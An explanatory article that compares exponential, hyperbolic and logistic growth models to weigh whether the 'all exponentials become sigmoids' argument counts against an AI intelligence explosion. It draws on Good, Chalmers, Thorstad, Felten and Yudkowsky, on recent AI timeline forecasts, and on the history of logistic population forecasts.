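# Sigmoid versus exponential growth: do bounded-growth arguments count against an intelligence explosion?

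## What are exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth, and what is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems become more capable very quickly, and at an increasing rate, because they build their own successors. Whether one could happen, and how far it could go, depends partly on the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Hyperbolic growth speeds up so sharply that, in the equations, the growing quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.

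The S-curve is behind a common reply to forecasts of very powerful AI, the slogan that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how it is usually used. Someone shows a chart of AI capability climbing towards a level marked "High", and someone else redraws it so that the line flattens out before it gets there. Alexander finds the slogan annoying but concedes that it is true. Cases in an epidemic, for example, multiply while there are plenty of people left to infect and slow down when there are few. He objects that the slogan gives no date for the bend. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite side, arguing that growth stops when resources run out. But it agrees that what matters is when the curve flattens, since a limit reached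 only once AI has used up the universe would come very late.

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

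The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, then it can design a better machine than the best one people can design. Since people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

Good's argument implies a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but not how fast their intelligence rises or whether it has a limit. Suppose the first machine beats its human designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the one after that 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine is better than the last, as Good's reasoning requires, but none gets 20 points ahead of the original designers. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink like this, and for growth to keep speeding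 up, they must get larger or arrive sooner.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers use the term more broadly than others. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where an AI builds an entirely new system rather than modifying itself, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which it said had not happened yet.

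Recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense is already happening. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would earlier have in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The writer Eryk Salvaggio discusses both figures in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He doubts that they point to an intelligence explosion, because a computer can check automatically whether code works, and progress on checkable tasks need not carry over to the rest of research. Ord's broad definition has the advantage of leaving that dispute open, because it treats recursive self-improvement as a mechanism and an intelligence explosion as only one of its possible results.

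### Three growth equations

Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and t be time. The growth rate, dA/dt, is how much A gains per unit of time at a given moment. Each kind of growth follows from a rule that relates this rate to the current value of A.

For exponential growth the rule and its solution are

dA/dt = kA

A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting value, e is the constant 2.718…, and k is the growth rate. Ord's illustration is a population of animals, with k as the birth rate minus the death rate. The population gains a fixed fraction of itself each year, so the time it needs to double never changes. That time is 0.69 divided by k.

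Hyperbolic growth comes from raising A to a power, p, the feedback exponent:

dA/dt = kA^p

With p equal to 1 this is the exponential again. With p between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential; an exponent of one half, for instance, makes A rise with the square of time. With p above 1, a doubling of A more than doubles the rate of growth, and the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / [1 − (p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)t]^(1/(p−1))

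The formula's behavior depends on the term in square brackets, which starts at 1 and shrinks steadily as t increases. When it reaches zero, at t = 1/[(p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)], the formula divides by zero and A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

An old thought experiment shows where an exponent of 2 might come from. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and calls it the "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research while running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Each year of research raises speed by a fixed percentage,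 so a faster machine gains more in absolute terms. A faster machine also does more research in each calendar year. Multiplying the two effects makes the rate of growth proportional to A².

The logistic curve is the simplest S-curve. Scientists first used it for populations, and in *The logistic equation*, a chapter of mathematics course notes, the example is a colony of bacteria. Exponential growth would need an endless supply of food and space. A better model lets the growth rate per bacterium fall as the colony gets bigger, and the simplest way to do that is to let it fall in a straight line:

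dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, which biologists call the carrying capacity. The bracket is the fraction of the room below the ceiling that is still free. It is close to 1 when A is small and reaches zero when A equals K. In the form that Lumen Learning gives in its calculus course, with the symbols changed to match, the solution is

A(t) = A₀Ke^(kt) / [(K − A₀) + A₀e^(kt)]

If the starting value is far below the ceiling, the denominator is almost exactly K early on. The two Ks cancel, leaving the plain exponential A₀e^(kt). Much later, the terms with e^(kt) dominate and cancel, leaving K.

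The inflection point is where A gains most per unit of time. Plotted against A, the rate of growth, kA − kA²/K, is a downward-opening parabola that is zero at A = 0 and A = K, so its peak is midway, at K/2. Yearly gains increase until A reaches half the ceiling, then shrink. But the percentage growth rate falls from the start, and by the inflection point it is down to half of k.

K is harder to identify for an AI system than for bacteria. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested one possibility in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). The universe may hold only a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as more are discovered, and K would be the total number of these facts. Sandberg also lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", one of which is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where progress begins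 to slow.

### The curves side by side

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of one unit a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. The table adds two hyperbolas with the same start and practically the same initial growth rate as the other curves. One has an exponent of 2, and the other has an exponent barely above the exponential's.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, K = 1,000 | Hyperbolic, p = 1.1 | Hyperbolic, p = 2 |
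|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 35.4 | – |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 1,024 | – |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 169,351 | – |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | infinite | – |

For three years the exponential and logistic curves stay within 2% of each other, a gap too small for most real measurements to detect. At year 5 the logistic is 13% lower, and at year 7 it is less than half the exponential. The logistic curve's inflection comes at year 6.9, when A passes 500 and is growing at 250 a year. Until then, someone tracking absolute gains would see only acceleration.

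The exponential always takes 0.69 years, or a little over eight months, to double. On the logistic curve, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the curve never completes the last one, from 500 to 1,000. On the hyperbola with p = 2, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks.

Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal. Raising p from 1 to 1.1 barely changes the result in the first year, but multiplies it by more than 150 by year 7. Sandberg similarly concluded from a range of models that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

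All of these shapes depend on the scale that A uses. Ord gives the example of chess engines, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the engines have improved exponentially. A hyperbola still reaches infinity on the same date if we take its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. A scale with a maximum removes the infinity. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, the same system's share of correct answers only reaches 100%.

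### The claim that the slogan leaves out

Many models of an intelligence explosion predict faster growth than the steady exponential in the slogan. According to Ord, a common approach in recent work is to write the growth rate of AI capability, A, as kA^p and ask whether p exceeds 1. If it does, capability follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. Other equations outgrow every exponential without doing so. The exponent might be high because better AI adds to the research workforce. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then work on the next improvement. But ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, and p could end up below 1. A forecaster who expects p above 1 is predicting shorter and shorter doubling times, which a chart of an exponential bending into a sigmoid doesn't show.

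Sandberg found few, if any, writers who thought infinite progress in finite time was plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it. People who use the models expect the equation to stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population. It reached infinity on a date they gave, half in jest, as Friday 13 November 2026. *1960*, an earlier essay by Alexander in Slate Star Codex Abridged, says one reason the hyperbola failed is that even with unlimited food, a population can't do more than double in each generation. This limit on the speed of growth would have broken the hyperbola even if the Earth had had room for any number of people.

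Hyperbolic growth can also hit a ceiling, in which case it forms the lower part of an S-curve. Adding the logistic factor to the p = 2 case gives dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000). With the same start, ceiling and initial growth rate as the logistic curve in the table, this curve reaches 99% of the ceiling in just over one year instead of 11.5, and its inflection point is at two thirds of the ceiling instead of half. More generally, Ord says that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good model sooner than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

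## Who uses the argument, and does a ceiling by itself rule out an explosion?

People who say that every exponential becomes a sigmoid can mean three things about AI. They may mean only that growth has to stop somewhere. They may mean that it will stop soon, or at a modest level, before AI gets far beyond human ability. Or they may mean that progress will never speed up along the way, because each improvement will help less with the next. The second claim implies the first, but otherwise none of them implies another.

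The claim that growth must stop needs little support. Sandberg argues from physics that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth, so growth that uses up resources has to slow down to match. This limit doesn't make growth level off, because a cubic curve keeps rising forever. Sandberg finds it less obvious that knowledge or culture has an upper limit.

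To show that growth will stop soon or at a modest level, a critic needs an estimate of how far the ceiling is above present AI, or a reason why progress should slow by some date. The fact that exponential growth eventually levels off provides neither, which is Scott Alexander's complaint about the slogan.

The claim that progress will never speed up is about feedback, and it means that the exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p is at most 1. "Speed up" has to refer to percentage growth here, not absolute growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates the difference: going from 1 to 2 is the same percentage growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. On a logistic curve, percentage growth always falls.

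Some other curves with ceilings don't share that feature. For the capped hyperbola dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000), the percentage growth rate is A(1 − A/1,000). Starting from A = 1, this rate rises until A reaches 500, when it is about 250 times its initial value. So growth can accelerate a great deal despite a ceiling, even in the stricter sense.

### A ceiling a million times above the start

A curve can also be explosive even if its percentage growth rate never rises. Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000, at first doubling every two months. It passes 1,000 after 20 months, about two hours later than a pure exponential would. After 40 months, the pure exponential would have doubled 20 times and reached the ceiling, while the logistic curve is just past half the ceiling. Up to that point, each month brings a bigger gain than the last. Capability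 reaches 99% of the ceiling after 53 months.

This curve is a sigmoid, and by most definitions it is also an intelligence explosion. In his reply to commentaries on his original article, Chalmers defines the explosion as a rapid increase to intelligence far greater than human levels, which is a finite target. If the starting value of 1 is human level and 1,000 counts as far above it, the curve reaches that target in under two years.

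The table changes the ceiling and the initial doubling time.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Initial doubling time | Time to half the ceiling | Time to 99% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 1,000 | 2 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| 1 million | 2 months | 40 months | 53 months |
| 1 billion | 2 months | 60 months | 73 months |
| 1 million | 2 years | 40 years | 53 years |

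Making the ceiling a thousand times higher delays the slowdown by only 20 months. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand about the ceiling and still expect growth to slow at dates less than two years apart. In the last row, growth has the same million-fold ceiling but takes decades, and few people would call it an explosion. In the first row, growth is fast but ends at ten times the starting level. To rule out an explosion, a critic has to argue that growth will be about that slow or the ceiling about that low. The height of the real ceilings is an empirical question, and "a million times as capable" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

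### Critics who expect an early bend or a low ceiling

The physicist Theodore Modis used the logistic curve against Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Kurzweil accepts that any single method of making progress reaches its limits, but holds that a new one then takes over, so technology as a whole keeps accelerating. As Sandberg recounts, Modis collected lists of turning points in evolution and history and estimated how much complexity each had added, assuming that the bigger the jump, the sooner the next one came. The best fit was a single logistic curve with the present near its midpoint. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such turning points doubles every decade. Modis replied by disputing that the data were independent and criticising Kurzweil's methods and the assumption of acceleration.

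If Modis's fit is right, growth is about to slow, and the future will add only as much complexity as the past has. But the data are weak evidence for either side. Sandberg warns that recent events seem more dramatic than distant ones, that there are few data points, and that it is easy to pick the ones that suit a theory. The fits also cover the long history of life and technology, and Sandberg doubts that such data can support or refute an intelligence explosion, which would begin with a new mechanism.

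Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific case in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, based on what they called the "complexity brake": the further scientists get in understanding a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They allowed that a singularity might happen eventually but thought Kurzweil's date of 2045 was far too early, so the brake supports a claim about timing. Their argument also depends on the premise that human-level software requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and developers have since built very capable language models without that understanding.

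*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues from the general slogan to a low ceiling for AI. It begins with bacteria filling a petri dish, then lists five constraints on AI: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world. The author expects these to limit AI to around the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", so that it would resemble a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. According to the post, anyone who predicts exponential growth is claiming that there are no constraints at all, when a single one is enough to stop it. A single constraint does eventually stop growth, but the level at which growth stops depends on the constraint. One commenter agreed that the curve would be a sigmoid but expected it to flatten far above human level.

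Thorstad's is the most careful of these arguments. He argues against the claim that growth will stay exponential or hyperbolic until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow first. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can't speed up a tenth of an algorithm, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Hardware runs into limits on energy and transistor size. And intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between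 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became that much more intelligent.

Most of this concerns how far growth can go. Thorstad grants that research often shows constant or increasing growth in its early stages, and that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. He compares this to world population, which grew very rapidly until it reached 4 billion in 1975 but which the United Nations expected to level off at about 11 billion, less than three times as many. Whether AI is in a similar position depends on how much growth remains, and even Thorstad's bottleneck would allow a tenfold speed-up. If that applied to research as a whole, ten years of progress would take one. He says his reasons put the burden of proof on believers in an explosion but don't make one physically impossible.

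### Critics who expect no acceleration

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in 2018 that self-improvement might barely speed up progress. In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he first rejects infinite growth and then considers exponential growth, which he says need not be dramatic, since a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially. He then points out that for more than 30 years, computing power and algorithms for chess improved exponentially while the programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers produce only linearly better designs. Felten turns this into an equation in which the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T log T. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000,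 it rises about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold for a straight line.

Felten's curve rises without limit but never explodes, whereas the million-fold logistic curve explodes and then levels off. So whether growth has a ceiling does not by itself determine whether there is an explosion.

The argument's weak point is its choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord noted. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a gain of 2,400 points is also a million-fold improvement in the odds. The chess record doesn't show which scale is closer to the one that matters for AI, which is how much a better machine adds to research. Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design behaves like chess, though he finds it very plausible. He concludes only that Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

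François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, reached a similar view in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he estimated that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially, and he attributed this to problems getting harder and coordination getting more difficult. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a mind can't undergo an intelligence explosion on its own. The writer Ramez Naam and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expect diminishing returns to offset much of the feedback from self-improvement.

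*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a factory to show how a self-improvement loop can exist but be too weak to sustain itself. The owner spends $5 million on research that makes a $10-million-a-year operation 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself and can't finance an accelerating series of improvements. The author expects generative AI to level off well short of superhuman ability until someone finds a new approach, and expects self-improvement to have only a minimal effect in the near term. The author is much less confident about what happens after AI exceeds the best human researchers, and thinks capabilities could conceivably then accelerate rapidly within a few months or years.

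### The replies

Chalmers concedes that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but his argument needs only a finite number of steps. If superintelligence means a hundred times human ability, and every generation of machines is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough, and the argument doesn't depend on any progress after that.

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle that could stop such a sequence. The first is structural, such as an upper limit on intelligence or diminishing returns. The second is that the ability to design better AI might improve without much improvement in the other abilities people care about. The third is what he calls a defeater, something that prevents machines from using their abilities. A shortage of resources could be a defeater, and he acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature run down for that reason, but he thinks foreseeable energy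 supplies would last for many generations of AI. He considers it more likely that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to a limit on intelligence.

Chalmers says less about diminishing returns, which he regards as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He suggests that a small advantage in design ability can make a large difference, citing Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer when an average person would not have. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will persist over many generations. Thorstad is right about the example, but his objection doesn't apply to the early generations.

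Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the strength of the feedback as the main issue and introduces it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The supply of uranium was finite in either case, so Fermi could not have worked out how fast the reaction would grow from that fact alone.

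Yudkowsky uses k to separate three outcomes, without claiming that AI behaves like uranium. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which the gains from each round of improvement quickly shrink to nothing, much as Felten later suggested. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the economy. If k is well above 1 and the delay between rounds is short, the result is an explosion.

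Yudkowsky argues for an explosion, partly because human evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more selection to produce each substantial gain in intelligence. He admits that his short version of this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". To critics who, like Chollet, point to the steady pace of science, he replies that scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent. This is a good reason to doubt that the past pace of science sets an upper limit, but it doesn't show that k for AI is above 1.

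Some defenders of an intelligence explosion don't assume a particular growth curve. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), citing Modis, state that they do not assume technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped.

### Equations that reach infinity

Some growth models reach infinity on a particular date, and Sandberg discusses growth theorists who rejected such models for that reason alone. Using an equation equivalent to dA/dt = kA^p, where A is knowledge, they ruled out p above 1 because of the infinity. They also ruled out p below 1, because knowledge would then have started from zero at some date in the past. That left only p = 1, which gives plain exponential growth.

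The impossibility of infinity rules out p above 1 only if the equation has to hold for all time, and Sandberg sees no reason to require that of a simplified model. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities. Physicists take these as a sign that the theories stop applying there, but still use them elsewhere. Sandberg would judge a growth model by how well it fits past and present growth, and would take the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the equation will become dominant before that point.

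Discarding the impossible part of a model may change its forecast very little. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If the equation fails as soon as intelligence reaches the thousandfold level, the forecast loses only about its last three days. Thorstad's better objection is to the model's feedback, the assumption that progress gets easier as machines get more intelligent. Bostrom supported this assumption with the history of computer chips, but chip makers sustained their progress by greatly increasing their research effort.

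The missing factor may also stop growth only temporarily. In a model of cities from Sandberg's survey, wealth and innovation grow more than in proportion to population, which sends growth towards infinity. The model's creators expect resources to run short first, after which the city shrinks unless an innovation lifts the limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle has to be shorter than the last. If innovations keep arriving in time, the bounded cycles together produce growth that accelerates on average.

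### The forecasts now under attack

Much of the current argument concerns forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, describes coding agents that speed up AI research, which produces better coding agents. In the scenario, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of one another in 2027.

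The group's dates have since moved in both directions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it had expected. By April, progress looked faster again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

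The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's own contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

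These forecasters already assume that growth is bounded. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which underlies part of the November update, the intelligence explosion levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The model also allows for slower growth in computing power, investment and energy well before then. In some of its simulations AI goes from fully automated research to superintelligence in months, and in others the explosion fizzles out and further progress depends on getting more computing power. The outcome depends largely on whether AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments faster than useful new ideas get harder to find.

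The model's creators do expect one quantity to shoot up to infinity eventually, which is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. That would mean that AI outperforms people on tasks of any length, which a system of finite ability could do. Superintelligence is also a finite target, defined in the model as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks.

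So to refute these forecasts, a critic would have to show that the ceiling is below the forecast milestones or that progress will slow before reaching them, not just that growth must end. In one of the November update's methods, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and it reaches the level of the best human researchers by the end of 2027. The evidence for the recent pace is thin, since it comes mainly from one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if the estimate is about right, an S-curve would have to start flattening within roughly a year to make this forecast wrong.

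## Why do populations follow S-curves, and how well did the curve predict them?

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by at most a fixed amount in the same time. If 7 million people started with just enough to eat, there would be 112 million after a century and food for only 35 million. After 225 years there would be 512 people for every 10 the land could feed. Malthus concluded that hunger and misery would hold the population down long before then.

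The statistician Udny Yule complained in 1925 that this argument "tells us very little". It proves that a population in a confined area can't keep doubling, but not which curve it will follow instead. Scott Alexander made much the same complaint about the sigmoid slogan a century later. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints Yule's remarks alongside the work of Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who first proposed a specific curve.

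### From crowding to a curve

Verhulst published his curve in 1838 and named it "logistic" in 1845. He began with the United States, where the population had slightly more than doubled every 25 years since 1790, as he expected in a country with plenty of good land. In Europe, the percentage growth rate was falling. Verhulst assumed that each added person lowers the rate by the same amount, which he admitted was just the simplest of infinitely many possible guesses.

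The logistic equation follows from that one assumption. Let N be the number of individuals. In an empty environment each has b offspring a year on average and dies at a rate d. Every additional individual takes food and space from the rest, which lowers the birth rate by a small amount u and raises the death rate by a small amount v. The net growth rate per individual is then

(b − uN) − (d + vN) = k − cN

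where k = b − d and c = u + v. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = N(k − cN) = kN(1 − N/K), with K = k/c

The ceiling therefore follows from the assumption about crowding. K is the population at which births and deaths balance, and if each individual harmed the others half as much, K would double.

If we picture the environment as K places, the ratio of occupied to vacant places, N/(K − N), grows exponentially at the rate k forever, even as N flattens out. For N to go from 10% of the ceiling to 90%, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes 4.4/k years.

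The straight-line fall in growth is the assumption most open to doubt. Crowding might barely slow growth until the food is nearly gone, or it might have its greatest effect while the population is still small. Either would give a different curve, possibly with its inflection point well away from half the ceiling.

### Gause's test tubes

The logistic curve describes some laboratory populations well. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), put five individuals of the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum* into half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counted their descendants daily for six days. Growth was fast at first, then slowed, and the numbers levelled off at about 375 towards the fourth day. The fitted growth rate k was 2.309 per day, so an uncrowded population would double about every seven hours.

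| Day | Animals on the fitted curve | Share of places still vacant | Growth per day without crowding | Growth per day with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 94.5% | 47.1 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 137.2 | 63.3% | 316.8 | 200.0 |
| 3 | 319.0 | 14.9% | 736.6 | 109.7 |
| 4 | 369.0 | 1.6% | 852.0 | 13.6 |

Gause knew that a close fit doesn't prove that the assumed mechanism is right. In separate experiments with yeast, he directly measured the factors holding back growth, and the result matched what the logistic equation implied, which is better evidence than the fit alone. But he also reported lopsided curves for some species, and for some single-celled animals growth did not slow gradually as the population filled the available room. He regarded the equation as a first approximation.

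The test tube meets the equation's assumptions unusually well because it holds a single species in a fixed volume, and nothing can get in or out.

### The American census

The biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed arrived at the same curve without knowing of Verhulst's work. *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (Pearl and Reed, 1920) fitted it to the thirteen American censuses from 1790 to 1910. In its final form, the curve had a ceiling of 197.27 million and an inflection point in 1914, which implied that the country was already about halfway to its maximum population.

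The forecast did well for two decades. Pearl, Reed and Kish found in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940) that it had been 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They fitted a new curve that included the three later censuses, and its ceiling was lower, at 184 million. They declined to say which curve would do better in 1950. The table gives populations in millions.

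| Year | Original curve | Curve refitted in 1940 | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.7 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The population passed both ceilings during the 1960s. By 2010 it was 308.7 million, according to LibreTexts' *United States Population Chart*, whereas the original curve had predicted 188 million. Refitting the curve with more data had made the forecast worse because the new data included the 1930s. Economic depression kept births and immigration low in that decade, and this temporary slump made the population appear close to its ceiling.

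Pearl and colleagues had always said that the curve would hold only without a serious change in economic, social or natural conditions, and that they would fit a new one after such a change. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any failed forecast can count as evidence that conditions changed. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the later excess to the United States being an open system, which people can enter from outside.

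Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* refits the curve to all the censuses up to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million people. The refitted curve puts the 1790 population at 7.8 million, about twice the true number.

The ceilings predicted for France and the world were also wrong. PlanetCalc's *The Verhulst model* notes that Verhulst's model, applied to the French data available to him, gives a maximum of 38.6 million people, but France had 67.4 million in 2020. When the world had about 2.1 billion people, Pearl drew a curve for its population, which he expected to level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later, according to Time's *Flattened Population*. World population had reached 4 billion by 1975.

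### Feller's objection

The early success of the American forecast encouraged people to treat the logistic as a law of nature. The mathematician William Feller thought a good fit was poor evidence of such a law. In *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940), he fitted the logistic and several other S-shaped functions to S-shaped experimental data, and the logistic did not fit best by the usual criteria.

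The logistic has three adjustable constants, which set its ceiling, growth rate and timing. Many other S-curves also have three, including the lopsided Gompertz curve, which reaches its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling instead of the logistic's 50%. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz to fit a wider range of data than any other three-constant S-curve. But two curves can fit the same data about equally well and still have very different ceilings.

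Someone in 1910 who was sure that the American population would follow an S-curve would still have known very little about where its growth would end. Pearl and Reed's logistic curve passes exactly through the census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, and is off by at most 3.3% at the censuses in between. A Gompertz curve, also an S-curve, fitted to the same three counts is off by no more than 5% at the others. Its ceiling is about 10.9 billion people, 55 times as high as the logistic's. Its forecast for 2010 is 477 million, which was too high by about as large a factor as the logistic forecast was too low.

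### Overshoot and collapse

Growth with a limit need not even be S-shaped. The logistic equation assumes that crowding slows growth immediately, but often there is a delay, for example because animals born in a time of plenty need more food when they grow up. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put a delay, τ, into the equation:

dN/dt = kN(t)[1 − N(t − τ)/K]

The growth rate now depends on how crowded the environment was a time τ earlier. When the population first reaches K, the bracket still contains the earlier, smaller population, so growth continues past K for a time τ. Then the population shrinks, and it keeps shrinking for a while after falling below K.

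The population's long-run behavior depends on kτ, the growth rate multiplied by the delay. Below 0.37, the population still rises smoothly to the ceiling. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots the ceiling and swings around it, but the swings die away. Above 1.57, the swings never stop, and at kτ = 2 each peak is about 40 times as high as the trough that follows. At the growth rate of Gause's *Paramecium*, a delay of just over 16 hours would keep the population from settling.

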